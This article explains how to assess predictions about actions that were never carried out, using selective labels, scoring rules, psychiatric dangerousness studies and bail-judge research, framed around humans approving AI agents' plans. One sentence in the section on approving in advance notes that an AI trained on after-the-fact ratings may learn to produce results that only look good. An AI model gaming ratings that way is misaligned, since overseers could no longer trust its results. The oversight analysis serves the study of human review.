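# How well people judge the consequences of actions that were never carried out

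## What it means to judge an action that was never carried out

An unexecuted action is one that someone considered but did not carry out, so nobody observed its consequences. Such actions arise wherever one person needs another's permission. Judges refuse bail, banks turn down loans, doctors decide against a test, and engineers reject changes to a working system. These refusals usually rest on a prediction of what the action would do. Psychologists, statisticians and medical researchers have studied how accurate such predictions are, and the same question now applies to people who approve or refuse plans written by artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

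Suppose an AI agent proposes to move a company's customer database to a new server over a weekend. An engineer reads the plan, expects it to lose the orders that come in during the move, and rejects it. No orders go missing that weekend, but this doesn't show that the engineer was right, because the same thing would have happened if the plan was safe. Monday's records would have shown whether the move lost orders if the engineer had approved it, but rejecting the plan meant that this evidence was never produced.

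### Potential outcomes and selective labels

Statisticians describe this situation with two potential outcomes, only one of which ever occurs. Y(1) is what happens to a given case if the action goes ahead, and Y(0) is what happens if it does not. For the database, Y(1) is the state of the orders on Monday after the move, and Y(0), the outcome the engineer saw, is their state on Monday without it.

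In *Threshold-crossing*, an article on drug trials, Eichler, Bloechl-Daum and colleagues (2016) recall Socrates telling a young man who wondered whether to marry that he would likely regret either choice. The man would only learn the consequences of the choice he made. Similarly, nobody can measure a drug's effect on a single patient, because that effect is the difference between two potential outcomes, only one of which occurs. A randomized trial gets around this problem for groups by making the treated and untreated patients alike on average, so the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group without the drug. Reviewers, however, refuse the plans that look bad to them rather than a random selection, so the approved plans are a poor guide to the refused ones.

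Data of this kind have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is available only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in machine learning, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant. Medical researchers had described a very similar problem decades earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on "verification bias", the error in estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy when only selected patients have the definitive examination.

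D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that wanted to know whether a statistical model could improve on its loan officers. Repayment records showed which was right when the officers had made a loan that the model would have refused, but there were no such records when the officers had refused a loan that the model would have made.

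Collecting more data in the same way does not help. The goal is to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given the recorded features X of a case. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the records give only P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability among cases that a human let through (D = 1). The two can differ whenever the human noticed something that X leaves out. Some kinds of case have no recorded outcomes at all, because nobody ever lets them through. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling those gaps with the experts' own verdict wherever experts almost always agree, on the assumption that such agreement signals correctness. That may be a sensible way to train a model, but it cannot show whether the experts are right, and the proposal does not address what happens when they share a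 misconception.

Some refusals need no test. Eichler and colleagues speak of "parachute cases", after the observation that nobody needs a trial to know what happens to people who jump from an aeroplane without a parachute. A plan to delete the only copy of the database is a parachute case. But a reviewer can feel just as sure about a plan whose consequences are much less clear.

### Three questions about the future

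"What will happen anyway?" is a question about events that the action does not affect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a policymaker in a drought deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so its owner needs only a good forecast. The policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain. In their notation, a payoff π depends on an action X₀ and an outcome Y, and the value of changing the action is

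dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

Calculating ∂π/∂X₀ requires predicting Y, the amount of rain, because an umbrella is worth more in heavier rain. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome. It is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't change the rain, while the value of a rain dance depends entirely on it.

Many forecasts offered as guides to action predict what will happen but not how an action would change it. According to *From algorithms to action* (2024), a typical medical model predicts how patients will fare if doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. Schools have used models that predict which pupils will drop out, but not what would keep them in school. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study of one such system in Wisconsin, which suggested that it had weak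 or no effects on student success.

The answer to "What will happen if we do X?" is Y(1), the outcome if the action is taken, but the question comes before anyone has decided. *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this question is confused with the previous one. The study used a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk, which gave smokers a median risk of 3.9%. Changing "current smoker" to "ex-smoker" and running the model again lowered the median to 2.5%. But people who have quit may differ from people who still smoke in other ways, and a method designed to estimate the effect of quitting itself gave 2.8%. For lowering blood pressure, the estimates varied with the causal method used, with a median risk of 4.9% falling to somewhere between 3.2% and 4.5%. Predicting the effect on a particular person is harder still. In *Predicting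 What Will Happen When You Intervene*, Cartwright and Hardie (2017) offer social workers rules of thumb for predicting what a step would do for one client, and say that models built this way are never entirely reliable.

"What would have happened had we done X?" is about the same Y(1) as "What will happen if we do X?", but the evidence differs. Anyone can check a prediction about doing X by doing X, and a refusal rules that out. The engineer with the database plan had to predict what would happen if the plan were carried out, and a researcher who wants to grade the engineer's refusal has to work out what would have happened if it had been.

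### One hundred plans

A reviewer makes a false approval by letting through an action that turns out to be harmful, and a false refusal by blocking one that would have been harmless or good. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 plans, approves 60 and refuses 40, and 6 of the approved plans go badly. The number of refused plans that would have gone badly, b, is unknown.

| | Would go well | Would go badly |
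|---|---|---|
| Approved (60) | 54 | 6 (false approvals) |
| Refused (40) | 40 − b (false refusals) | b |

The reviewer's correct decisions are the 54 good approvals and the b good refusals. Since b can be anything from 0 to 40, the share of correct decisions lies between 54% and 94%. The share of bad plans that the reviewer caught, b/(b + 6), lies between 0% and 87%. The visible part of the record looks rather good, because 90% of the approved plans went well.

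The records do not even show whether reviewing the plans was better than approving all 100 unread. Approving everything would have produced 94 − b correct decisions, where b is the unknown number of bad plans among the 40 refused, so the reviewer did better only if b is more than 20. This comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) allows for unequal losses by assigning a loss of 1 to a false approval and ℓ to a false refusal. If a false refusal is a tenth as bad as a false approval (ℓ = 0.1), the reviewer did better if at least 4 of the 40 refused plans were bad.

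We can narrow the range by assuming that the refused plans were at least as risky as the approved ones, of which 10% went badly. Then b is at least 4, and the reviewer was right at least 58% of the time. This assumption is mild, so it narrows the range only a little. Narrowing it further requires outside information, such as the differences between strict and lenient judges that researchers have used in studies of bail.

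The width of the range always equals the share of refusals, so the problem is worse for kinds of review with more refusals. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take single steps, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The unseen outcomes there can shift the share of correct decisions by only 3 percentage points. For whole plans, the website Hyrax, reporting on Anthropic's figures, puts the rejection rate at 39%, close to the rate in the example. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different plan.

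A count of bad plans also doesn't show how bad each one is. One catastrophic plan among the 40 could matter more than all 6 visible failures. *Hidden Tails* (2026) extends the same reasoning about selective observation to tail risk, the size of the losses in the worst cases, and finds that the data are again compatible with a range of values.

The phrase "go badly" doesn't distinguish harm the action caused from harm that would have happened anyway. If the old server was going to fail that weekend whatever anyone did, then approving the move and losing the orders looks like a false approval, although refusing it would have saved nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their framework, which considers only one potential outcome per case. Considering both potential outcomes requires stronger assumptions.

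### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Researchers learn more from reviewers who state probabilities than from reviewers who answer yes or no. To score those probabilities, researchers start with the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. If someone carries out another 100 plans and 20 of them go badly, the base rate of bad plans is 20%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with a bad plan coded 1 and a good plan coded 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

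| Forecaster | Forecasts that a plan will go badly | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for all 100 plans | 20 went badly | 0.16 |
| Ben | 80% for 20 plans, 5% for the other 80 | 16 and 4 went badly | 0.07 |
| Cleo | 90% for the same 20 plans, 40% for the other 80 | 16 and 4 went badly | 0.17 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one plan from another. She is a respectable forecaster but useless as a reviewer, because she has no reason to reject one plan before another. Ben is equally well calibrated and can tell the plans apart. Cleo sorts the plans exactly as Ben does but overstates the danger so much that her Brier score is slightly worse than Ana's. Cleo's fault is much easier to fix than Ana's. Someone who knew Cleo's record could read her 90% as 80% and her 40% as 5%, but no such adjustment would help Ana tell the plans apart.

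Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad plan received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. Ana's AUC is 0.5, the value expected from guessing, and Ben's and Cleo's are both 0.875.

Kleinberg and colleagues' study of real hip and knee replacements shows the same contrast between a base rate and a forecast for individuals. Among 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery, too soon to gain much from it. Among the tenth of patients whom a statistical model rated most at risk, 24.2% died in that period.

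All these scores need outcomes, and refused plans have none, so a reviewer's most pessimistic forecasts go untested. Suppose Ben reviews 100 plans and refuses the 20 that he gives an 80% chance of going badly. He gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and when they go ahead, 4 of them go badly, which matches his forecast exactly. His record would look the same even if only 2 of the 20 refused plans would have gone badly, in which case he should have forecast 10% for them instead of 80%.

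Reviewers have the same incomplete record to learn from. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) gives the example of an employer who cannot see how rejected job applicants would have performed. Acting on a favourable judgment can also help make it come true, as when a new employee does well because of the training that came with the job. In a formal model, Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions under which people could gain and keep confidence in poor judgment. In an experiment reported in *Constructivist Coding* (2007), however, selective feedback did not make people worse at learning a simple decision task. They seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from general knowledge of the task. It is unclear how far this applies to bail or surgery, because no feedback would correct a wrong guess about the missing outcomes.

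### Approving in advance or judging afterwards

An overseer, either a person or a system standing in for one, can approve an AI's plans in advance or judge results afterwards. Approval in advance means accepting or refusing a plan based on its predicted consequences, before the AI carries it out. When judging results afterwards, the overseer rates an action after seeing what it led to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a familiar form of approval in advance, in which the agent asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file.

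An overseer who judges an action after it is carried out can use evidence instead of a forecast, although knowing the outcome can distort their view of the decision. The main drawback is that any harm has already happened. An AI trained on such ratings may also learn to produce results that only look good. An overseer who judges a plan in advance can stop a harmful one, and at least one training method, MONA, rewards an AI based on approval given before anyone knows the outcome. But this protection depends on how accurately the overseer predicts consequences, and when the overseer rejects a plan, nobody ordinarily finds out how accurate the prediction was.

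The outcome of an action that was never carried out usually stays unknown, but in a few settings something reveals it. Courts have freed psychiatric patients whom doctors wanted to hold as dangerous, and lenient judges release defendants whom stricter colleagues would have detained. Some patients whom emergency doctors sent home without testing them for a heart attack later turn out to have had one. Some patients stay on life support despite a bleak prognosis. A randomized trial goes ahead regardless of what experts forecast about its result. A researcher can also rerun a simulation with the other choice, or carry out an AI's plan in a test environment after a reviewer has rejected it.

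## Psychiatric patients held as dangerous and released by court order

In 1966 New York State began moving 967 psychiatric patients from two maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals, because a court ruling required it to. The state had refused to do this earlier because it considered them too dangerous, and they had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. The transfer let researchers check the consequences of an action the state had refused to take.

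Johnnie Baxstrom was serving up to three years for assault in New York when a prison doctor certified him insane in 1961, and the state sent him to Dannemora, a secure hospital run by the prison authorities. His sentence ended that December, but he stayed at Dannemora because the Department of Mental Hygiene had already decided, without a hearing, that he was unsuitable for an ordinary ("civil") hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the laws, because other people facing such detention could have a jury review their sanity and a court decide whether they were dangerous. The Court did not decide whether Baxstrom was dangerous.

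The 18 civil hospitals that received the patients expected trouble. They set up secure wards and offered their staff judo training, as the Baltimore court psychiatrist Jonas Rappeport recalls in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"*. A year later, according to *Operation Baxstrom After One Year*, many of the patients were living on open wards, the hospitals had released more than 200, and doctors had certified only seven as too dangerous for a civil hospital.

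Henry Steadman, a sociologist at the state's Department of Mental Hygiene, led the longer follow-up. His 1973 talk, *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, describes coding the records of 246 patients, including all 47 women and a random sample of the men. Over about four years, 20% of them had a record of assault, 15% in a civil hospital before any release and another 5% later. The count included attacks that injured nobody. Of all 967 patients, 26 had returned to a secure hospital by 1970 (a later chapter by Steadman gives 24). Hospitals released 121 of the sampled patients into the community, where they spent an average of 28 months. Police arrested 21 of them, and courts convicted nine.

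About four in five of the state's refusals therefore look like false refusals. They may still have been justified, because a patient can be too dangerous for a civil hospital without being more likely than not to attack someone. A 20% chance of assault might be reason enough to keep a patient out. But at that rate, holding the whole group was better than moving it only if confining a harmless patient in a secure hospital was less than a quarter as bad as admitting an assaultive one to a civil hospital. That is hard to believe after 14 years of confinement.

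The state's judgments were better than chance, however. In the two years before the ruling, psychiatrists had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same two hospitals, and Steadman found recorded assaults for only 6% of them. Outcomes are therefore known for both the approved and the refused patients, which is rare, and the refused patients were about three times as likely to be assaultive. Age may explain much of the difference. The approved men were 58 on average at transfer, against 48 for the Baxstrom men, and more of the approved men died during the follow-up.

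It is also unclear whose predictions the transfers tested. The Supreme Court noted that every psychiatrist who testified on the point at Baxstrom's own hearings saw no reason to keep him out of a civil hospital, and that officials overruled them. Steadman treated the detentions as implicit psychiatric predictions, which is reasonable for the group but doesn't show what any one doctor would have predicted.

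Pennsylvania provided a similar test after a federal court held in 1971, in *Dixon v. Attorney General*, that the state had unconstitutionally committed patients to a maximum-security hospital. Thornberry and Jacoby's *The criminally insane* describes how 586 of them left the hospital. The psychologist John Monahan's review of the early research, *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, reports their finding that 14% of 438 of these patients injured another person within four years.

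### Defendants whom psychiatrists had rated

A 1971 New York law made it possible to test explicit predictions. It required two psychiatrists to report whether each felony defendant who was unfit to stand trial was dangerous. The law defined a dangerous person only as one whose presence was dangerous to the safety of others. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed 256 such defendants for three years. The psychiatrists had rated about 60% of them dangerous. Those rated dangerous and those rated not dangerous all went first to maximum-security hospitals, and most people in each group later returned to the community.

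Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that 13 of the 96 released defendants rated "dangerous" were arrested for a violent crime (14%), as were 11 of the 70 rated "not dangerous" (16%). Arrest rates for any crime were 49% and 54%, respectively. During the initial hospital stay, 42% of the "dangerous" group were assaultive, compared with 36% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

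Cocozza and Steadman (1976), in *Failure of Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerousness*, called their results clear and convincing evidence, a legal standard of proof, that psychiatrists could not predict dangerousness. The numbers are rather small to support that conclusion. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in violent arrest rates runs from about 13 percentage points lower in the "dangerous" group to 9 points higher, so the psychiatrists may have had modest skill that the study could not detect. About 90 defendants also never reached the community during the follow-up, and these may have been the most dangerous. But the study would probably have detected a difference large enough to justify detaining one group and freeing the other.

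The psychiatrists' written reasons partly explain this. Among the 149 defendants for whom they gave reasons for a "dangerous" finding, they cited delusional or impaired thinking for 56% and actual or alleged assaults before the arrest for only 17%. Monahan's later book, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981), lists past violence among the factors most closely related to future violence, and concludes that mental illness does not appear to be related to violence in people with no violent history. If the book is right, the psychiatrists were relying on the wrong evidence.

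Longer examinations might not have helped. In a 1966 experiment described in the same book, psychologists predicted students' grades from either four facts or those four plus 18 more. With the extra facts, they were more confident but less accurate.

### Why nobody noticed

Courts and the public went on trusting these predictions even though they were poor, and newspaper coverage may help explain why. Steadman begins with four defendants in Albany County, New York, who had all spent time in psychiatric hospitals. In 1973 and early 1974, police arrested two of them for killings, a third hanged himself in jail, and the fourth ranted in court for 20 minutes. The Albany newspaper asked whether the people running the state's hospitals were qualified, since they had failed to recognise dangerous patients. No newspaper could have run a similar story about detained patients who would have harmed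 nobody, because nobody could identify them.

This is the problem of selective labels, and Steadman gives one reason it was so hard to notice here. Few mentally ill people are violent, whatever a psychiatrist says about them. A psychiatrist who detains far too many people will therefore see few of those released do harm, and will seem to have a nearly perfect record.

Monahan lists the missing feedback first among seven likely causes of overprediction. Another is that releasing a patient who then attacks someone brings a great deal of bad publicity, while detaining a harmless one brings almost none. A prediction of violence could also be the only legal way to get a patient into treatment. Psychiatrists may therefore have rated some patients "dangerous" more to get them treated than to forecast violence. If so, a count of wrong predictions makes psychiatrists look like worse forecasters than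 they were.

Judges provided little independent check. Steadman found that in the competency cases they agreed with the psychiatrists about 90% of the time. Courts continued to rely on such predictions despite the new evidence. In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), the Supreme Court let Texas make some death sentences depend on a prediction of future violence. The Court acknowledged that the prediction was difficult but did not accept that it was impossible.

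### Objections to the early studies

Rappeport accepted that the doctors were wrong about the Baxstrom patients in 1966, but thought they might have been right earlier. All of these patients had been assaultive in the past, and people become less violent as they age. If they had been released after four years in hospital instead of 14, more of them might have been violent, as predicted. Rappeport also suggested that after a long and unpleasant confinement, people control themselves to avoid going back. Both points limit what the transfers show about younger patients, and Steadman also warned that the Baxstrom patients were not typical of new admissions. Neither point justifies the decision to go on holding them, because the state never released the patients and so had no way of finding out whether the predictions had gone out of date.

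Most of the assaults that Steadman counted took place in hospitals, and half of the patients were still hospitalized after four years. The transfers were therefore a good test of whether these patients could live in a civil hospital, but a weaker test of whether they could live at home. The hospitals chose whom to release, which could have made the released group look safer than the rest. But patients with a record of assault were released almost as often as the others, and release depended more on having someone outside the hospital who would take an interest in them.

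A more serious problem is that official records miss a lot of violence. Monahan cites a survey of eight American cities in which victims had reported only 40 to 50% of violent crimes to the police, and many reported crimes never lead to an arrest. Police also take some violent people to hospital instead of charging them. So some of the apparent false refusals must have been correct. This matters more for absolute figures, such as the 14% in Pennsylvania, than for comparisons like the one between the two groups of defendants, unless the records missed more violence in one group than in the other.

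The share of predictions that prove correct also depends on how violence is defined. In one study that Monahan describes, 16% of the people the researchers predicted would be assaultive later committed or attempted homicide, assault or rape. The figure rose to 53% when the definition also included robbery, all sex offences, weapon offences and disturbing the peace.

The main contrary result came from Harry Kozol and colleagues in Massachusetts, who spent ten years assessing almost 600 offenders, mostly men convicted of sex crimes. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker separately examined each offender. Of the 49 people the courts released against the team's advice, 35% committed a serious assault, compared with 8% of the 386 whose release the team recommended.

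Steadman objected that the two groups had unequal time in which to offend. Of the 386, 82 had spent an average of 43 months in treatment before release, which left them only 5 to 11 months free before the study ended. Eighteen of the 49 had also been treated, but they were free for 18 to 24 months. Kozol's team did not publish the times for anyone else. Steadman concluded that the data could not show that dangerousness was predictable, but this may go too far. Even if the 82 are left out and every assault in the recommended group is assigned to the other 304 people, the assault rate for those 304 is only about 10%. The unpublished times would have to be very uneven to account for the rest of the gap between the two groups. Taken at face value, the result still means that a large team with unusually full information was wrong about two of every three people it called dangerous.

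The Patuxent Institution in Maryland reported a similar pattern. Courts released 286 patients against the advice of its staff. Within three years, 46% of those released directly from the hospital had committed a new offence, as had 39% of those who first had a trial period of conditional release. The rate was 7% among patients whom the staff recommended for release and continued to treat as outpatients on parole. The continued treatment may explain part of that difference, and the figures include nonviolent offences.

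### Shorter and conditional predictions

Monahan concluded in 1981 that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one of three predictions of violence over several years. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, credits Charles Lidz and Edward Mulvey with much of the later change in how researchers studied such predictions. They let clinicians make conditional predictions, giving one probability of violence if the patient stayed sober, for example, and another if the patient did not. An unconditional prediction requires judging both how a patient will behave in a given situation and whether that situation will arise, and a clinician may be good at only the first. Lidz and Mulvey also asked patients about their own violence instead of relying on official records alone.

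Over six months, 53% of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent were violent, against 37% of a matched comparison group. The clinicians did better than chance for men but not for women, whose rate of violence they underestimated.

Zeiss, Tanke and colleagues, in *Dangerousness Commitments* (1996), studied 31 patients at a California veterans' hospital whose doctors had sought to hold them as dangerous for another 180 days. Over one to five years, 61% of them assaulted someone, compared with 26% of 31 similar patients for whom the doctors had not sought a longer hold. The groups did not differ during the first year, perhaps because the longer hospital stays prevented some assaults. The difference came from patients from ethnic minorities, of whom 15 of 18 in the first group and 2 of 9 in the second assaulted someone. Among white patients, the figures were 4 of 13 and 6 of 22. Zeiss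 and colleagues could not tell whether minority patients were more predictable or whether staff recorded more of their assaults.

| Study | Predicted dangerous | Comparison group | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom patients | 20% | 6% | Any recorded assault, about 4 years |
| New York defendants | 14% | 16% | Arrest for violent crime, 3 years |
| Kozol's team | 35% | 8% | Serious assault, about 5 years |
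| Patuxent | 39–46% | 7% | Any new offence, 3 years |
| Lidz and Mulvey | 53% | 37% | Any violence, 6 months |
| Zeiss and colleagues | 61% | 26% | Any assault, 1 to 5 years |

In every study but one, the people whom clinicians or officials considered dangerous did more harm than the comparison group. Differences in age, treatment and time at liberty explain some of that, but probably not all of it. Clinicians seem to have been somewhat able to tell who was more likely to do harm, but they overestimated how likely it was. In four of the six studies, most of the people they called dangerous did nothing that the researchers counted as harm.

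By 2000 researchers had also built structured tools to replace or support clinical judgment. With one of them, the HCR-20, a clinician scores 20 risk factors from 0 to 2 and adds up the scores. Its results have been mixed. Medical Xpress' *Conditional release programs often work for criminally insane* (2018) reports that the forensic psychologist Michael Vitacco found the HCR-20 poor at predicting which people acquitted by reason of insanity would return to custody after conditional release. But most of those who returned had broken a rule, such as a ban on alcohol, or had become more ill, so the finding is weak evidence of how well the tool predicts violence.

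The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which Steadman helped to run, followed 939 psychiatric patients after they left hospital and interviewed them every ten weeks. Its researchers built a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question, to identify only the patients at especially high or low risk. Overall, 18.6% of the patients were violent in the first 20 weeks. Steadman reports that the rate averaged 45% in the high-risk groups and 5% in the low-risk groups, and that the tree left about a quarter of the patients unclassified. The researchers built the tree using these same patients, so the gap would probably be narrower among new ones. The study also followed only patients whom a hospital had discharged, so it has no outcomes for those whom doctors thought too dangerous to release.

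## Bail judges and the defendants they detained

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, attach conditions such as drug testing, or set bail, a sum of money that the defendant loses by not returning to court. Many defendants cannot pay, so researchers usually treat the decision as a choice between release and detention. Judges are supposed to base the decision on a prediction of misconduct (failing to appear in court or, in most states, committing a new crime) and leave guilt and punishment for later.

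Bail records have selective labels, meaning that they show whether a defendant would miss court only if the defendant was released. For the New York psychiatric patients, a court ruling moved the whole group at once, which let researchers see the missing outcomes. Nothing similar has happened with bail, so researchers rely on disagreement among judges, since one judge may release a defendant whom another would jail.

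Researchers can learn very little from the records unless they use that disagreement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm that scores defendants' risk. From the records alone, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what the detained defendants would have done if released.

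### Two judges and one hundred defendants

Many courts rotate judges through shifts, so the judge who hears a case depends mainly on who is working when the defendant arrives. Within one courthouse and one kind of shift, assignment is therefore close to random, and lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers check this by comparing recorded characteristics, such as age and criminal record, between the lenient and the strict judges' defendants.

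Suppose two judges each hear 100 defendants, and the two groups are alike. The counts of people are averages, so they need not be whole numbers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 60 |
| Misconduct among those released | 18% (16.2 people) | 10% (6 people) |
| Detained | 10 | 40 |

Suppose also that A releases everyone B would release, plus 30 more people. Of A's 16.2 cases of misconduct, 6 are then among the people B would also release, and the other 10.2 are among the additional 30, a rate of 10.2/30, or 34%. A's records thus provide the outcomes for these 30 people that are missing from B's records.

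About 20 of the 30 would have caused no trouble, so by being stricter, B makes 19.8 more false refusals and 10.2 fewer false approvals. The extra strictness is worthwhile only if a false refusal is less than about half as bad as a false approval.

The calculation depends on A releasing everyone B would release, a condition economists call monotonicity. It means that the judges differ in how much risk they accept but agree about who is risky. Suppose instead that A detains 10 people whom B would release, and releases all 40 whom B would detain. The 34% figure would then not be the misconduct rate of any actual group of people. The rate among the 40 would be 25.5% if the 10 are harmless, and 40.5% if the 10 include all 6 of the people who misbehave after B releases them.

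Some conclusions hold even without monotonicity. Since the two groups are alike, the same number of people in each would misbehave if released. That number is at least 16.2, the number who misbehaved among those A released, and at most 26.2, because A detained only 10 people. Six of the people B released misbehaved, so between 10.2 and 20.2 of B's 40 detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, a rate between 25.5% and 50.5%. Based on B's records alone, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

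Angelova and colleagues use extrapolation to get a single estimate. If a judge released everyone, no outcomes would be missing, whomever that judge considered risky. Few judges release nearly everyone, but researchers can plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extend the line to 100% release. The line through A and B reaches 20.7% there, which implies a misconduct rate of about 37% among B's detained defendants. A line based on dozens of judges, some of whom release nearly everyone, is more reliable than one based on two, and researchers need to extend it less. The method still depends on the average relationship between release and misconduct continuing up to 100%, but individual judges can disagree about who is risky.

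Judges seem to disagree about which defendants are riskier. If monotonicity held, more lenient judges would release riskier defendants and so see higher misconduct rates among those they released. Angelova and colleagues found no such relationship, and judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates.

### Whom New York's judges released and jailed

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of bail, used 758,027 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They then tested the model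 on cases they had not used to train it.

Mistaken releases can be observed directly. Among the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% were arrested for a new crime before their case ended. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that judges in the study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%.

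A judge might recognise these risks and accept them. To test whether judges tolerate risk or misjudge it, Kleinberg and colleagues examined which additional defendants stricter judges jail. A stricter judge who agreed with the model about risk would start with the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions by jailing the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of those detentions came from that group.

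A method called contraction helps to settle whether the judges or the model is right, which their disagreement alone doesn't show. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known. The researchers treat those the model rates riskiest as jailed, until the detention rate matches a stricter judge's, and then count the misconduct among the rest. In the example, they would remove the 30 riskiest of A's 90 released defendants and compare misconduct among the remaining 60 with misconduct among B's 60. Because the method only adds detentions, they never have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

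In New York, the stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges, which reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing defendants in order of the model's predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. An increase of 13.0 points could have reduced failures to appear by 32.9%. This comparison might overstate the model's advantage, because it keeps the lenient judges' own detentions and so credits the model with any special skill those judges had at spotting the worst risks. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for such a skill and did not find it.

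Kleinberg and colleagues' most quoted results come from a simulation that requires stronger assumptions. If the model had ranked all the defendants, the city could have had about 25% fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail, or about 42% fewer people in jail with the same number of failures. The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, and assumes their outcomes would have matched those of released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed them because of something worrying they saw in court, the estimates are too optimistic. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such unrecorded information. The gains were smaller in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, which also counted new arrests as misconduct: 18.8% less misconduct with the same number of people in jail, or 24.5% fewer people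 in jail with the same amount of misconduct.

The mistaken detentions were among low-risk defendants. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that a very large share of the New York defendants had a predicted risk close to zero, and that judges jailed about 10% of this group.

To find out why judges make these errors, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges by predicting from the recorded facts whether they would release a given defendant. The model did much better than the real judges, even though the judges had the same facts and also saw the defendant in person. The factors that led judges to depart from their usual decisions, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, seem to have been mostly noise.

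The current charge also misled judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges were most likely to release a high-risk defendant when the charge was minor, and tended to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious.

### Testing judges one at a time

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022), the economist Ashesh Rambachan objects that this comparison pools the judges together. He argues that pooling them requires assuming they all have the same preferences and the same kind of private information, and that they care equally about detaining every kind of defendant. Under those assumptions, a judge who is deliberately lenient with young people would look like a poor forecaster.

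His own test checks whether any preferences and any private information could explain a particular judge's decisions. Suppose a judge predicts accurately and releases everyone whose risk is below some threshold. Then in every group of defendants, the average risk must be below the threshold for those released and above it for those detained. Now suppose that 40% of the high-risk defendants whom the judge released failed to appear, while at most 25% of the low-risk defendants whom the judge detained would have done so. No threshold fits both facts, so the judge must have mispredicted. The 40% comes from the records, and the upper limit of 25% comes from more lenient judges' cases, as in the example of A and B.

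The test has to compare defendants who are alike in any respect that the judge might care about for its own sake. Rambachan shows that if every recorded characteristic could matter in that way, any pattern of decisions would be defensible. He therefore assumes, for example, that judges may treat people differently by race and age, but that past missed court dates matter only because they predict future ones. If such an assumption is wrong, a judge's preference may count as a prediction error. A judge who was lenient with married defendants out of concern for their families could fail the test without mispredicting anything, if married defendants were also riskier.

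In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024), Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the city. After a correction for testing many judges at once, between 20% and 32% failed, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed to affect the judges' preferences. These figures are minimums, because a judge can mispredict quite often and still pass. At least 64% failed when misconduct also included new arrests, but New York law did not require judges to predict those.

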